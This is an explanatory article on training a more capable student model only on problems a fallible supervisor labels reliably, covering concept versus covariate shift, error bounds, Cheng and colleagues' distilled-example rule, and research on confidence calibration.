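# Training only on problems the supervisor labels reliably: turning concept shift into covariate shift

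## The problem: a supervisor whose labels get worse as problems get harder

Filtering by reliability is a method for training a machine-learning model, the student, on labels from a fallible supervisor, which may be a person or a weaker model. The student is usually more capable than the supervisor. Developers keep the training problems on which the supervisor is very likely right, discard the rest, and rely on the student to generalize to problems the supervisor would get wrong.

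In most machine learning, the labeler knows the task better than the model does. For example, a radiologist marks tumors on scans, and the model learns to find them. Reinforcement learning from human feedback depends on the same arrangement. People rate a language model's outputs, and training reinforces the behavior they rate highly. In *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, a paper from OpenAI, Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023) argue that this arrangement stops working once models become more capable than their raters. Their example is an assistant that writes a million lines of complicated code. Raters could not reliably tell whether such code follows the user's intentions or is safe to run, yet training would depend on those judgments.

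Human labels lose accuracy well before that point. *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Easy Training Data for Hard Tasks* (Hase, Bansal and colleagues, 2024) cites estimates that experts correctly answer about 90% of the questions in MMLU, a broad collection of exam questions, but at most 72% of those in GPQA, a collection of graduate-level science questions. On some specialized physics problems, people with a doctorate or working toward one err as much as 40% of the time. The comparison between MMLU and GPQA is rough because they differ in more than difficulty, but accuracy is lower on the harder questions, as one would expect.

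Weak models have a similar problem as supervisors. *Weak-to-Strong Generalization under Distribution Shifts* (2025) has a weak model label data unlike its training data, as a stand-in for people who annotate unfamiliar and difficult domains. On ImageNet-C, a set of artificially corrupted photographs, the stronger student did worse than its supervisor on 11 of 19 types of corruption.

Most of the evidence on this subject comes from such stand-ins. Burns and colleagues set the pattern by fine-tuning a small language model on true labels, having it label new problems, and fine-tuning a much larger student model on those labels. This setup makes experiments quick and lets researchers score the student against true answers, but Burns and colleagues acknowledge two weaknesses. Future models will probably represent human behavior very well, so they may copy human errors more readily than today's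 students copy a small model's errors. Today's students were also pretrained on a great deal of competent human work, which may make their abilities artificially easy to draw out.

### A running example

Suppose that a supervisor labels 1,000 training problems of three levels of difficulty. All the numbers are inventions for the sake of illustration.

| Difficulty | Training problems | Correct labels | Wrong labels | Supervisor's accuracy | Share of training problems | Share of problems in use |
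|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 600 | 590 | 10 | 98% | 60% | 20% |
| Medium | 300 | 240 | 60 | 80% | 30% | 30% |
| Hard | 100 | 30 | 70 | 30% | 10% | 50% |
| All | 1,000 | 860 | 140 | 86% | 100% | 100% |

Overall, 14% of the labels are wrong. Half of the wrong labels are on the hard problems, which make up only a tenth of the training set but half of the problems in use. If the supervisor's accuracy at each level of difficulty stays the same, its overall accuracy falls from 86% on the training mix to about 59% on the mix in use. A student that copied the supervisor perfectly would have the same drop in accuracy.

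### The truth, or the supervisor's answers

A labeling rule is the probability of each label given the problem. For the question "Is 91 prime?", the true rule puts all the probability on "no", since 91 is 7 times 13. A hurried supervisor might say "yes" seven times in ten, so the supervisor's rule puts a probability of 0.7 on "yes".

A student trained on the supervisor's labels could learn either rule. The two rules agree on most of the training problems. Where they disagree, ordinary training favors the supervisor's rule, because it penalizes the student for every departure from the supervisor's label. The student might still do better than its supervisor because of what it learned beforehand. Burns and colleagues reason that a model able to write complicated code should also have some internal representation of whether the code does what the user asked. The labels would then only have to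 train the student to use that representation, and imperfect labels might be enough.

The usual measure of success is the performance gap recovered (PGR), which compares the student with its supervisor and with a ceiling, namely the same student model trained on true labels:

PGR = (student's accuracy − supervisor's accuracy) ÷ (ceiling accuracy − supervisor's accuracy)

If the supervisor scores 60%, the ceiling is 90% and the student reaches 75%, the PGR is 0.5. A student no better than its supervisor has a PGR of 0. Burns and colleagues found that their largest students often had PGRs above 0.5 on standard language tasks, but only about 0.1 when predicting which of two chatbot responses people would prefer.

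Researchers still use performance gap recovered (PGR). In Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026), two people spent a week improving existing methods and reached a PGR of 0.23 with a pair of small models. A group of AI agents later reached 0.97. According to The Decoder's *Claude beat human researchers on an alignment task*, the gains vanished in production, so a high PGR on one test bed is weak evidence about another.

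Burns and colleagues also found direct signs of imitation. Their students agreed with the supervisor more often than the supervisor was right, so they had picked up some of its mistakes. When the student was much more capable than the supervisor, its accuracy on the true labels often rose and then fell within the first pass through the data. Stopping at the best moment would have raised the PGR by about 15 percentage points on the language tasks, but finding that moment requires the true labels. More encouragingly, larger students copied the supervisor's errors less than smaller ones did.

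How much a student copies its supervisor's errors depends heavily on the kind of errors. In one experiment, Burns and colleagues gave the supervisor a subset of the student's features, so that the student could reproduce the supervisor's predictions exactly. The student barely improved on its supervisor. When they replaced the supervisor's errors with the same number of random ones, the student was far more accurate than its labels, because random errors have no pattern for it to learn.

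A supervisor that fails on hard problems is closer to the first of these conditions. Burns and colleagues describe good labels on easy examples and poor labels on hard ones as a natural kind of systematic error. Collecting more labels from the same supervisor does not help against such errors and may hurt, since it gives the student more examples to learn them from. They note that with unlimited data, naive training should produce perfect imitation and a PGR of zero.

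### Two ways in which training can differ from use

*Dataset Shift in Machine Learning* (Quiñonero-Candela, Sugiyama and colleagues, 2009) defines covariate shift as a change in the mix of problems between training and use while the labeling rule stays the same. The chapter *Environment and Distribution Shift* in the textbook *Dive into Deep Learning* gives the example of a classifier that learns to tell cats from dogs in photographs and then has to do so in cartoons. The pictures look different, but what counts as a cat has not changed.

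Concept shift is a change in the labeling rule. The textbook's example is soft drinks in the United States, where the same drink has different names in different regions. *Generalization vs. Specialization under Concept Shift* (2024) limits the term to a change in the relation between input and label, while some writers use it for any change in the data. The narrower sense is the one that fits the problem of a fallible supervisor.

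Concept shift is not a perfect fit, because the truth does not change when a supervisor makes mistakes. The rule differs between training and use only because the training labels come from the supervisor, while in use the correct answers are what matter. *Learning Stable Predictors from Weak Supervision under Distribution Shift* (2026) makes a related distinction. Work on concept drift, another name for concept shift, typically assumes that labels correspond to a stable truth, while a weak supervisor's labels are indirect measurements that depend on context. The paper therefore coins the term "supervision drift" for cases where the relation between problems and weak labels varies between contexts.

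The running example contains both kinds of shift. Hard problems are five times as common in use as in training, which is covariate shift. The supervisor also mislabels many medium problems and most hard ones, which is concept shift.

Concept shift is harder to correct than covariate shift. Dive into Deep Learning gives an extreme example in which the pictures stay the same but all the "cat" and "dog" labels are swapped. A learner that sees the old labels and the new pictures cannot detect the swap. Covariate shift has established remedies, such as giving more weight to training examples that resemble the problems the model is used on.

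These remedies depend on the support of the training distribution, which is the set of problems it can produce. If the distribution contains only photographs, for example, cartoons are outside its support. Reweighting works only if every problem that can occur in use also had some chance of occurring in training. If that chance was zero, the required weight is infinite and there is no training example to apply it to.

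### The proposal

Filtering by reliability tries to replace concept shift with covariate shift. For each training problem, developers estimate the supervisor's reliability, the probability that its label is correct, and train the student only on problems with high estimates. Where the supervisor is right, its rule matches the true rule, so the student no longer sees labels that conflict with it. The remaining shift is in the mix of problems.

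The coverage of such a filter is the share of problems it keeps, and its purity is the share of kept labels that are correct. In the running example, a filter that keeps only the 600 easy problems has a coverage of 60%. Its purity is 590 out of 600, or 98.3%, compared with 86% before filtering. The number of wrong labels falls from 140 to 10.

The filter also discards 270 correct labels, 240 on medium problems and 30 on hard ones. It leaves the student with no training examples at the difficulty levels that make up 80% of the problems in use. If difficulty distinguishes the problems, these lie outside the support of the retained set, and reweighting that set cannot make up for their absence.

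The student has to generalize from the retained problems to the hard ones by itself, and the retained labels give it only limited guidance. On problems where the supervisor is right, "give the true answer" and "give the answer the supervisor would give" lead to the same label. Filtering therefore removes the incentive to learn the supervisor's errors, but it does not penalize a student that imitates the supervisor. Experiments are needed to show whether such a student exists after filtering and how it behaves on hard problems.

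### Where the idea comes from

Part of it appears in *Combining weak-to-strong generalization with scalable oversight* (Leike, 2023), a post by Jan Leike, who then helped lead OpenAI's work on supervising superhuman models and was a coauthor of the paper by Burns and colleagues. The post describes training a large model to generalize the concept "truth" from questions that humans can answer to difficult questions that they cannot. (Scalable oversight is the effort to strengthen the supervisor, for instance by giving human raters an AI assistant.) An earlier post, *Imitative Generalisation (AKA ‘Learning the Prior’)*, also starts from the restriction that training must begin with questions humans can answer.

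Leike explicitly allows for human answers that are less accurate than the model's own would be, and he does not propose a filter. He writes that people take a "leap of faith on generalization" on tasks that nobody can evaluate, and that a superhuman model may well understand when its overseers are taking it. He says he is not a fan of this leap, and suggests that the technique could instead be used to check models trained by other means.

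Ansh Radhakrishnan mentions this filter in a footnote to an Alignment Forum post responding to the same OpenAI paper. He writes that training a model on a less capable labeler's answers might still work well if the labeler labels only a small subset of the data, such as the points on which they are very confident. He credits the researcher Roger Grosse with the suggestion. Radhakrishnan also sketches a concrete version in which human raters compare two responses with the help of the model's own critiques and state how confident they are, and developers train a preference model on the confident comparisons.

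Radhakrishnan argues that the domains in which people can judge answers are not always the easier ones. He suggests that designing secure cryptographic protocols may be as difficult as AI safety research, but that people can evaluate the protocols better because they have put far more work into that field. If so, a set of reliably labeled problems could include very demanding ones, and the student would have to generalize to another subject rather than to a higher level of difficulty.

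Other researchers have studied training on easy data. Hase and colleagues define difficulty by people's ability to label the data correctly, and they ask whether cleanly labeled questions from simpler domains, such as high-school science, could replace noisy labels in specialized ones. Sun, Yu and colleagues (2024) ask a similar question about competition mathematics in *Easy-to-Hard Generalization*, where they provide solutions for problems of levels 1 to 3 but only the questions for levels 4 and 5. Both groups report encouraging results on the tasks they tried. But in *3 Challenges and 2 Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation* (Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues, 2026), no technique tested, including training on easy tasks, performed reliably under more realistic conditions.

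Burns and colleagues also ran experiments that trained on easy examples with true labels, and they gave terms for comparing the two lines of work. They call training on easy examples alone "a classic covariate shift problem", and say their main experiments have more to do with concept shift and noisy labels. They leave open which of the two better models the future.

In these experiments, the easy labels are correct by construction or by assumption. Sun and colleagues, for example, state that they assume high-quality human supervision on easy tasks. A developer with 1,000 labels from a fallible supervisor doesn't know that the easy ones are correct, and must first work out which labels to trust. *Trust Functions* (Uzunoğlu, Zhang and Khashabi, 2026) therefore treats learning from a weak supervisor as primarily a problem of data selection.

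## What filtering does to the two kinds of shift

A set of labeled problems combines a mix of problems with a labeling rule. Let p(x) be the share of problem x in training and q(x) its share in use. Let S(y | x) be the probability that the supervisor gives label y to problem x, and T(y | x) the probability that y is the correct label. Problem x then occurs together with label y with probability

- p(x) × S(y | x) in training, and
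- q(x) × T(y | x) in use.

The difference between p and q is covariate shift, and the difference between S and T is concept shift.

### Training without a filter

Without a filter, the training labels follow S on every problem. A student that fits them as well as possible gives the supervisor's most frequent answer, even when it is wrong.

Somerstep, Maia Polo and colleagues (2025), in *A Transfer Learning Framework for Weak to Strong Generalization*, prove a version of this for a simple linear model. Their student starts out with its own bias, and the supervisor's labels have another. Fine-tuning pulls the student toward the labels, while a penalty of strength η pulls it back toward its starting point. The student's expected squared error is then at least

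(1 / (1 + η))² × supervisor's squared bias + (η / (1 + η))² × student's initial squared bias.

With no penalty, the student takes on the supervisor's whole bias, and with a very strong penalty it keeps its own. If both biases are present, no value of η brings the sum to zero. If the supervisor's labels are noisy but unbiased, the errors average out and a student trained without the penalty has no bias, although it needs more data than it would with true labels.

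They also give an example with real models. Falcon 7B, a small language model instructed to talk like a pirate, answered that John Wayne played Billy the Kid in a film that in fact starred Paul Newman. GPT-3.5, a more capable model, could list words that rhyme with "instruct", but after fine-tuning on Falcon's pirate answers, it responded to the same request in pirate style and gave no rhymes.

This kind of concept shift can begin as covariate shift. In *Weak-to-Strong Generalization under Distribution Shifts*, the supervisor is a weak model that faces covariate shift when it labels unfamiliar data. Its errors on those data give the student a different labeling rule to learn from. The students rarely used their own abilities as fully as they did when the supervisor labeled familiar data.

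### Selecting problems

Suppose developers choose a region R of problems, such as arithmetic with numbers below 100, and keep every training problem in it, regardless of its label. The coverage p(R) is the share of training problems that fall in R. A problem x in R that made up a share p(x) of the original training set makes up p(x) / p(R) of the filtered set.

The labeling rule inside R does not change. Developers chose the problems without looking at the labels, so the fact that a problem is in the retained set carries no information about its label. The retained labels still follow S. If the supervisor is always right in R, then S and T are the same there, and the retained data have the probabilities

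p(x) / p(R) × T(y | x), for x in R.

In use, the probabilities are q(x) × T(y | x). Both expressions have the same labeling rule and differ only in the mix of problems. In this sense, filtering turns concept shift into covariate shift.

For this to work, developers need to know of a set of problems that the supervisor labels correctly, though they don't need to know the answer to any particular problem. They also have to describe problems fully enough. For example, if the name of a soft drink depends on the region of the country, x has to include the region, or the rule linking x to the label can change while x stays the same. *Learning Stable Predictors from Weak Supervision under Distribution Shift* examines a biological case, in which weak labels come from measurements of gene activity relative to a fixed reference. The researchers compute the labels the same way in every biological context,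 but the relation between features and labels may still change from one context to another. The paper presents this as a case study and leaves open how common it is elsewhere.

Outside R, the two rules still disagree, and the retained set has no examples there to tell the student which one to follow.

### Selecting labels

Developers could instead check each label and keep only the correct ones. If every problem has exactly one correct answer, all the retained labels follow the true rule. In the running example, a perfect check would keep 860 labels, including 240 on medium problems and 30 on hard ones. The retained set would still include every level of difficulty, but only 3.5% of it would be hard problems, compared with half of the problems in use. A developer who could check every label this way would have little need for the supervisor.

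Selecting on correctness has a less obvious effect when the truth is itself random. Suppose 70% of people prefer the first of two chatbot responses, and the question is whether a randomly chosen person will prefer it. The true answer is "yes" with probability 0.7. If the supervisor also answers "yes" with probability 0.7, independently of the person chosen, then the supervisor's answers have exactly the right distribution and there is no concept shift to remove.

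Suppose the filter keeps only the labels that match the true answer. The label and the true answer are both "yes" with probability 0.7 × 0.7 = 0.49, and both "no" with probability 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.09. The filter therefore keeps 58% of the labels, and 0.49 / 0.58 = 84% of those are "yes". A student trained on them will learn a probability of 84% instead of the correct 70%, so filtering has created concept shift that was absent from the original labels.

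The probability that a retained label on problem x is y is proportional to S(y | x) × T(y | x), where S is the supervisor's label distribution and T is the true one. For questions with two answers, this multiplies the supervisor's odds by the true odds. If both favor the same answer, its majority grows. If they favor different answers, the majority among the retained labels can differ from the true majority. For example, if the true probability of "yes" is 0.6 and the supervisor says "yes" with probability 0.3, "yes" makes up 0.18 / 0.46, or 39%, of the retained labels.

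The same distortion can arise without an answer key. If two raters independently say "yes" with probability 0.7 and developers keep only the labels on which the raters agree, "yes" again makes up 84% of the kept labels. This doesn't affect a student that only has to name the more popular response, but a student that has to estimate how many people prefer it will be overconfident.

### When some retained labels are wrong

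Few supervisors are always right on any large region. Suppose a share e of the retained labels is wrong, so the purity is 1 − e. Some concept shift then remains inside R, but we can bound the damage. For simplicity, assume every problem has exactly one correct answer.

Let d be the share of retained problems on which the student disagrees with the label, measured on problems it was not trained on. Whenever the student is wrong on a retained problem, either it disagrees with the label or the label is wrong, so its error rate on retained problems is at most d + e.

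The mix in use is different, so some retained problems will come up more often than they did in training. Let W be the largest ratio between a problem's share in use and its share in the retained set, for any problem in R. The student's mistakes inside R then contribute at most W × (d + e) to its error rate in use. Outside R the labels offer no guarantee, so the worst case is that the student gets every problem wrong. Together, this gives

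error in use ≤ W × (d + e) + share of problems in use that lie outside R.

The following table applies the bound to the running example, assuming that the student matches the retained labels exactly (d = 0) and that the mix of problems within each difficulty level is the same in training and in use.

| Retained problems | Wrong labels (e) | W | Problems in use outside R | Bound on error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
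| Easy | 1.7% | 0.2 | 80% | 80% |
| Easy and medium | 7.8% | 0.9 | 50% | 57% |
| All | 14% | 5 | 0% | 70% |

With only the easy problems, the calculation gives 0.2 × 1.7% + 80%, or just over 80%. The guarantee is therefore almost useless, even though the labels are nearly clean. W is below 1 here because easy problems make up all of the retained set but only a fifth of the problems in use.

The 70% figure for the unfiltered set is needlessly pessimistic because it applies the ratio for hard problems, 5, to every wrong label, including those on easy problems. Counting each level of difficulty separately gives 41%, which is the error rate of a student that copies the supervisor. The same method gives 56% for easy and medium problems together and still gives 80% for easy problems alone. By this measure, the guarantee gets worse with each level of difficulty that the filter removes.

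The case for filtering therefore depends on the student doing better outside R than the worst case, which guarantees of this kind cannot show. In the example, the supervisor is right on about 49% of the medium and hard problems in use combined. A student trained only on the easy problems will beat a perfect copy of the supervisor if it gets a larger share of those medium and hard problems right, and will otherwise do worse.

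The bound is also loose inside R because it doesn't depend on which labels the student disagrees with. A student that copies every wrong label has d = 0 and an error rate of e. If it instead corrects every wrong label, it has d = e and makes no errors, but its bound is twice as high.

Which of these happens depends on the kind of error. Burns and colleagues found that their students largely ignored random errors. They also tested errors that were easy to predict, such as errors tied to prompt length. At the same error rate, the students began to copy these much sooner than they copied a weak model's errors. The share of correct labels in a retained set is therefore an incomplete measure of the set's quality.

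### Distilled examples

Researchers studying noisy labels used the same approach before anyone applied it to supervisors of more capable models. In *Learning with Bounded Instance- and Label-dependent Label Noise*, Cheng, Liu and colleagues (2017) consider datasets with cheap labels, such as labels that developers collect from social media and search engines. Simpler theories assume that every label has the same chance of being wrong, or that the chance depends only on the correct answer. Cheng and colleagues let the chance of error depend on the example too, because people are more likely to mislabel a blurry or misleading image. Their assumption also covers a supervisor who makes more mistakes on harder problems.

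Their central concept is the distilled example, whose label is the most probable true answer. If 70% of people prefer the first response, the distilled label is "yes". A classifier that always gives the most probable true answer has the lowest possible error rate and is called the Bayes optimal classifier.

Cheng and colleagues prove that training on distilled examples leads to this same classifier, provided that the distilled examples have the same support as the target data. Every distilled label is the most probable answer, so the best classifier for the distilled examples gives that answer wherever there are examples. The mix of examples can therefore differ from the target data by any amount, as long as no part of the target data is missing entirely.

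The theorem applies to unlimited data. For m distilled examples, the paper shows that the student's expected loss exceeds the best achievable loss by at most a model-complexity term plus a term that shrinks in proportion to 1/√m. Both losses are measured on the mix of distilled examples, not on the target mix. The bound requires a suitable loss function and a model able to represent the best classifier.

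### A rule for finding them

Distilled examples are useful only if developers can find them without knowing the true answers. The rule that Cheng and colleagues propose uses the share of "yes" labels that a problem attracts. For a given problem, let

- v be the probability that the supervisor says "yes",
- t be the probability that the true answer is "yes",
- a be the probability that the supervisor says "no" when the true answer is "yes", and
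- b be the probability that the supervisor says "yes" when the true answer is "no".

They assume that a and b never exceed some known limits a_max and b_max, both below 1, and that a + b is below 1 on every problem. The rule is then:

- if v is greater than (1 + b_max) / 2, keep the problem and label it "yes";
- if v is less than (1 − a_max) / 2, keep the problem and label it "no";
- otherwise, leave the problem out.

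The proof takes only a few lines. The supervisor says "yes" either correctly or by mistake, so

v = t × (1 − a) + (1 − t) × b = b + t × (1 − a − b).

If "yes" is not the most probable true answer, then t is at most 1/2. Since 1 − a − b is positive, v is then at most b + (1 − a − b) / 2 = (1 + b − a) / 2, which is at most (1 + b_max) / 2. So if v is above that threshold, "yes" must be the most probable true answer. The argument for "no" is symmetric.

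When asked whether 91 is prime, the hurried supervisor says "yes" with probability 0.7. The true answer is "no", so b is 0.7 for this question. If developers know that b can be as high as 0.7, the threshold for "yes" is 0.85, and they correctly leave the question out. If they believe that b never exceeds 0.3, the threshold is 0.65, and they keep the question with the wrong label. The rule can therefore let in wrong labels when developers set the limit on b too low.

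The rule selects problems, not individual labels. If v is 0.95 for some problem and its label in the dataset is "no", the rule keeps the problem and changes the label to "yes". It can therefore correct isolated labeling errors as well as remove doubtful problems. In practice, developers have to estimate v, for example with a classifier trained on the noisy labels, which pools evidence from similar problems.

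### A supervisor who is always wrong

Requiring b_max to be below 1 excludes a supervisor who is always wrong on some problem. For example, if the supervisor always says "yes" to a problem whose true answer is "no", then b equals 1 for that problem.

Relaxing the condition to allow b_max = 1 would not help, because the threshold for "yes" would become (1 + 1) / 2 = 1. No problem can have a v greater than 1, so the rule would never label anything "yes". If the supervisor always says "yes" to a problem, v = 1 whether that answer is right or wrong, so no method that uses only the supervisor's answers can tell the two cases apart.

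A supervisor may well make the same mistakes every time. In the running example, 70 wrong labels on 100 hard problems could mean that the supervisor has a 70% chance of error on each problem, which the theorem allows, or that it would get the same 70 problems wrong every time, which the theorem excludes. A weak model that always returns the same answer to the same problem has an error rate of either 0 or 1 on each problem, so strictly speaking a single mistake violates the assumption. Pooling similar problems helps somewhat, because the estimate of v then reflects how often the supervisor is wrong on problems of that type, but it does not help if the supervisor is consistently wrong about the whole type.

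The requirement that a + b stay below 1 has a similar purpose. It makes v rise with t, so that more "yes" labels are evidence for a true "yes". A supervisor who violates it is uninformative or misleading on that problem.

### The problems in the middle

The rule leaves out every problem for which v lies between the two thresholds. If a_max and b_max are both 0.4, the excluded range is 0.3 to 0.7. This range widens as a_max and b_max rise, so developers have fewer problems to train on when the supervisor's worst case is worse.

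These omissions violate the condition of the same-support theorem. Cheng and colleagues state that training on the automatically collected examples alone "is not statistically consistent", meaning that even unlimited data does not guarantee the best classifier.

Their remedy is to choose some of the uncollected examples at random and ask human experts to label them. They assume that the experts give the most probable true answer. Random choice gives every uncollected example some chance of entering the training set, which restores the support. This remedy is hard to apply to filtering by reliability, because the supervisor struggles on the problems in the middle and there may be no better expert to ask. Developers can use it only to the extent that they can obtain checked labels, which are labels confirmed by a better source than the supervisor.

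Restoring the support still leaves the wrong mix. Expert labels are expensive, so problems from the middle band will be much rarer among the distilled examples than in the target data. Cheng and colleagues correct for this with importance reweighting, which multiplies the loss on each example by

weight(x) = share of x in the target data / share of x among the distilled examples.

The weighted loss, averaged over the distilled examples, equals the ordinary loss on the target data because the weights cancel the difference in the mix of problems. The method estimates the weights by choosing values that make the weighted distilled examples resemble the full set of training problems, which requires the problems but not their labels.

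The cancellation works only if the labeling rule is the same in both sets of data. Cheng and colleagues therefore assume that the distilled examples and the target data differ only in their mix of inputs, which is the covariate shift assumption. They concede that this may fail, and it does whenever the truth is random, because a distilled set turns a true probability of 70% into a constant "yes". Keeping correct labels distorts the probability less, raising it to 84%. They argue that the distortion does not matter for their purpose, since the most probable answer stays the same, and that with the expert labels their method is consistent whether or not the assumption holds. They include the reweighting mainly because it usually improved results in practice.

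### How well it worked

Cheng and colleagues tested their method on artificial data and two small real datasets. They simulated the label noise and used logistic regression as the model. One real dataset, UCI Image, contains about 2,000 examples in two classes. The other consists of handwritten sixes and eights from the USPS collection. The table gives the average percentage accuracy over 1,000 trials in the noisiest setting for each dataset.

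| Dataset | All noisy labels | Rule only | Rule and expert labels | Rule, expert labels and reweighting | True labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Artificial data, 3 expert labels | 88.6 | 89.5 | 98.2 | 98.4 | 99.7 |
| UCI Image, 20 expert labels | 68.7 | 64.5 | 73.6 | 75.6 | 83.1 |
| USPS digits, 20 expert labels | 77.7 | 82.2 | 83.4 | 83.2 | 98.1 |

Filtering alone beat training on all the noisy labels in every setting on the artificial data and the digits, but it did worse in four of the seven settings on UCI Image. The missing middle band is a likely reason, because adding 20 expert labels from that band to the filtered data raised accuracy by 9 percentage points in the noisiest setting. Adding the same labels to the unfiltered data raised accuracy by only half a point. Reweighting added up to 2 points on UCI Image and made almost no difference on the digits.

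These tests favored the method in two ways. The simulated errors were random, and their rate varied smoothly from example to example, whereas a real supervisor may repeat the same mistake on every problem of a certain type. The researchers also split each real dataset at random into training and test examples, so the test set had the same mix of problems as the training set before filtering. In the running example, hard problems are five times as common in use as in the unfiltered training set, and filtering widens that gap.

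### Where the limits come from

In the main version of the method, developers have to know a_max and b_max, which Cheng and colleagues acknowledge they seldom do. The formula for v implies that v lies between b and 1 − a, so b is at most v and a is at most 1 − v. Developers cannot use these limits directly in place of a_max and b_max, because the rule for "yes" would then require v to be greater than (1 + v) / 2, which is impossible. Cheng and colleagues therefore propose averaging the limits over the 10 most similar examples.

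This worked about as well as knowing the true limits, and sometimes better, which surprised the researchers. But an average over neighbors only approximates the true limit, so the proof no longer applies. Because the average comes entirely from the supervisor's labels, it also cannot reveal an error that the supervisor makes on all 10 neighbors.

In *Estimating Instance-dependent Bayes-label Transition Matrix using a Deep Neural Network*, Yang, Yang and colleagues (2022) extend the rule to questions with more than two possible answers. They keep an example with answer y if the estimated probability that the noisy label is y exceeds (1 + ρ_max) / 2, where ρ_max is the highest rate at which any wrong answer appears. They train a separate network on these distilled examples to predict how the labeler turns the best answer into a noisy one. They then train the student on the whole noisy dataset,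 rather than on the distilled examples alone, using that network to correct for the errors.

This brings back the examples the rule left out, but it requires the pattern of errors on the distilled examples to hold for the others. Yang and colleagues note that noisy data alone do not determine how true labels become noisy ones. The limit on the error rate therefore has to come from another source, and a developer who sets it too low will keep wrong labels without any sign of the error.

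## Judging reliability from the supervisor's own confidence and consistency

Cheng and colleagues' rule requires an upper bound on the supervisor's error rate, which developers cannot get from the supervisor's labels. If they instead score each label by how confident or consistent the supervisor is, they don't need this bound. But they lose the proof that the retained labels are correct, and they can only find out how good the score is by experiment.

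Developers can compute five such scores without knowing any true answers: the supervisor's stated confidence, the probability a model assigns to its answer, the consistency of repeated answers, agreement between several supervisors, and agreement with the labels of similar problems.

### Ranking and calibration

A score ranks well if correct labels tend to have higher scores than wrong ones. The usual measure is the area under the curve (AUC), which is the probability that a randomly chosen correct label has a higher score than a randomly chosen wrong one, counting ties as half. An AUC of 1 means the ranking is perfect, and 0.5 is no better than chance.

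A score is calibrated if it matches how often the labels are right. For example, 80% of the labels with a score of 0.8 should be correct. To measure this, researchers sort labels into groups with similar scores and calculate the expected calibration error (ECE):

ECE = sum over groups of (share of labels in the group) × |accuracy of the group − average score of the group|

In *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models*, Michael, BenShushan and colleagues (2026) sort answers by stated confidence into ten equally wide groups, plus an eleventh for answers with a stated confidence of exactly 100%.

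A score can have either property without the other. In the running example, 860 of 1,000 labels are correct. If every label gets a score of 0.86, the ECE is zero, but the AUC is 0.5 and the score is useless for filtering. If every correct label gets 0.99 and every wrong label gets 0.98, the AUC is 1, but the ECE is 0.13. A developer who treated these scores as probabilities and kept everything above 0.95 would keep all 140 wrong labels.

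Good ranking is enough to make the top half of the labels more accurate than the rest, but the developer also needs calibration to know how accurate that half is.

Both measures are averages over all problems, and they can hide failures on the hard ones. Suppose the supervisor in the running example gives each label a score of either 0.95 or 0.65:

| Difficulty | Labels with score 0.95 | Of these, correct | Labels with score 0.65 | Of these, correct |
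|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 550 | 545 (99%) | 50 | 45 (90%) |
| Medium | 120 | 105 (88%) | 180 | 135 (75%) |
| Hard | 30 | 15 (50%) | 70 | 15 (21%) |
| All | 700 | 665 (95%) | 300 | 195 (65%) |

This score is perfectly calibrated overall. If a filter keeps the labels with a score of 0.95, 95% of them are correct, but half of those for hard problems are wrong. The calibration also depends on the mix of problems. In use, where half of the problems are hard, only 80% of the labels with a score of 0.95 would be correct.

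The AUC can mislead in the same way. A score that depends only on difficulty could be 0.98 for every easy label, 0.80 for every medium one and 0.30 for every hard one. It would be calibrated at each level, and its AUC would be 0.87, compared with 0.76 for the score in the table. But it would be the same for correct and wrong hard labels, so a filter could only keep all the hard problems or none. To keep some hard problems with mostly correct labels, developers need a score that is accurate above the cutoff on hard problems specifically.

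### Confidence stated by people

The simplest score is the supervisor's own estimate of how likely its answer is to be right. This works only if supervisors notice when they don't know something.

Since the 1960s, psychologists have studied how well people's confidence matches their accuracy, usually with two-choice questions. Participants choose an answer and state a probability between 50% and 100% that they are right. In typical results summarized by Koriat, Lichtenstein and Fischhoff (1980), people were right about 75% of the time when they stated 90%, and wrong about 20% of the time when they were certain. Even if a filter kept only the certain answers in such a study, about 80% of the answers it kept would be right.

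People also tend to be overconfident on hard questions and underconfident on easy ones, which psychologists call the hard-easy effect. In a 1977 study, Sarah Lichtenstein and Baruch Fischhoff found that overconfidence changed to underconfidence when questions were easy enough for roughly 75% to 80% of participants to get them right. But they counted a question as hard if many participants got it wrong, which exaggerates the effect.

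Lichtenstein and Fischhoff (1980), in *How Well Do Probability Experts Assess Probabilities?*, avoided this problem by fixing the difficulty in advance. Each of their 500 questions compared two numbers, such as the populations of two cities or the dates of two historical events, and they classified a question as hard if the numbers were close together. Participants got 81% of the easy questions right and 58% of the hard ones. The hard-easy effect still appeared. Even among the 12 participants without any training, who were mostly overconfident overall, 10 were underconfident on the easy questions.

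The study also measured sensitivity to difficulty, which is the change in average confidence from hard to easy questions divided by the change in accuracy. The ideal value is 1. The untrained participants averaged 0.37, so when their accuracy fell by 10 percentage points, their confidence fell by less than 4. Participants who had practiced with feedback on their calibration did no better, at 0.30. Eight people who worked on this kind of research, including the two authors, reached 0.60.

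Training did help at the top of the confidence scale, which matters most for a filter. Untrained participants were certain of 22% of their answers, and 85% of those were right. Trained participants were certain of only 10%, and 96% of those were right. But these figures combine easy and hard questions, so they don't show how often participants were right when they were certain of their answer to a hard question.

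Knowing the subject makes a supervisor's confidence more reliable only in some respects. *Metaknowledge of Experts Versus Nonexperts* compared the two groups in climate science, psychological statistics and investment. Experts were less overconfident than nonexperts and more confident in their correct answers. But they were at least as confident as nonexperts when they were wrong, and their confidence was similarly poor at distinguishing answers likely to be right from those likely to be wrong.

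### Is the hard-easy effect an artifact?

Juslin, Winman and Olsson (2000), in *Naive Empiricism and Dogmatism in Confidence Research*, argue that much of the effect comes from the way psychologists measure it. They give three reasons:

- Random errors in stated confidence have only one way to go at the ends of the scale. Someone who should state 50% can only err upward, and someone who should state 100% can only err downward.
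- Overconfidence is confidence minus accuracy, so any error in measuring accuracy affects both sides of the comparison. If participants happen to guess well on a set of questions, the set looks easier than it is and the participants look underconfident.
- Confidence and accuracy are imperfectly correlated. When accuracy is unusually low, confidence therefore tends to be less extreme.

In 17 of their own datasets, overconfidence rose by 6.3 percentage points for every 10-point fall in accuracy. After they corrected for the first two problems, it rose by only 2 points, which was not statistically significant. They warn that errors in the two corrections could add up.

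They also found that overconfidence depended on how the questions were chosen. In 35 datasets, researchers drew the questions at random from a natural set, such as all German cities with more than 100,000 inhabitants. In 95 others, they selected questions in some other way, which may favor surprising facts and trick questions. Average confidence was 73% in both groups, but accuracy was 72% on the random questions and 64% on the selected ones.

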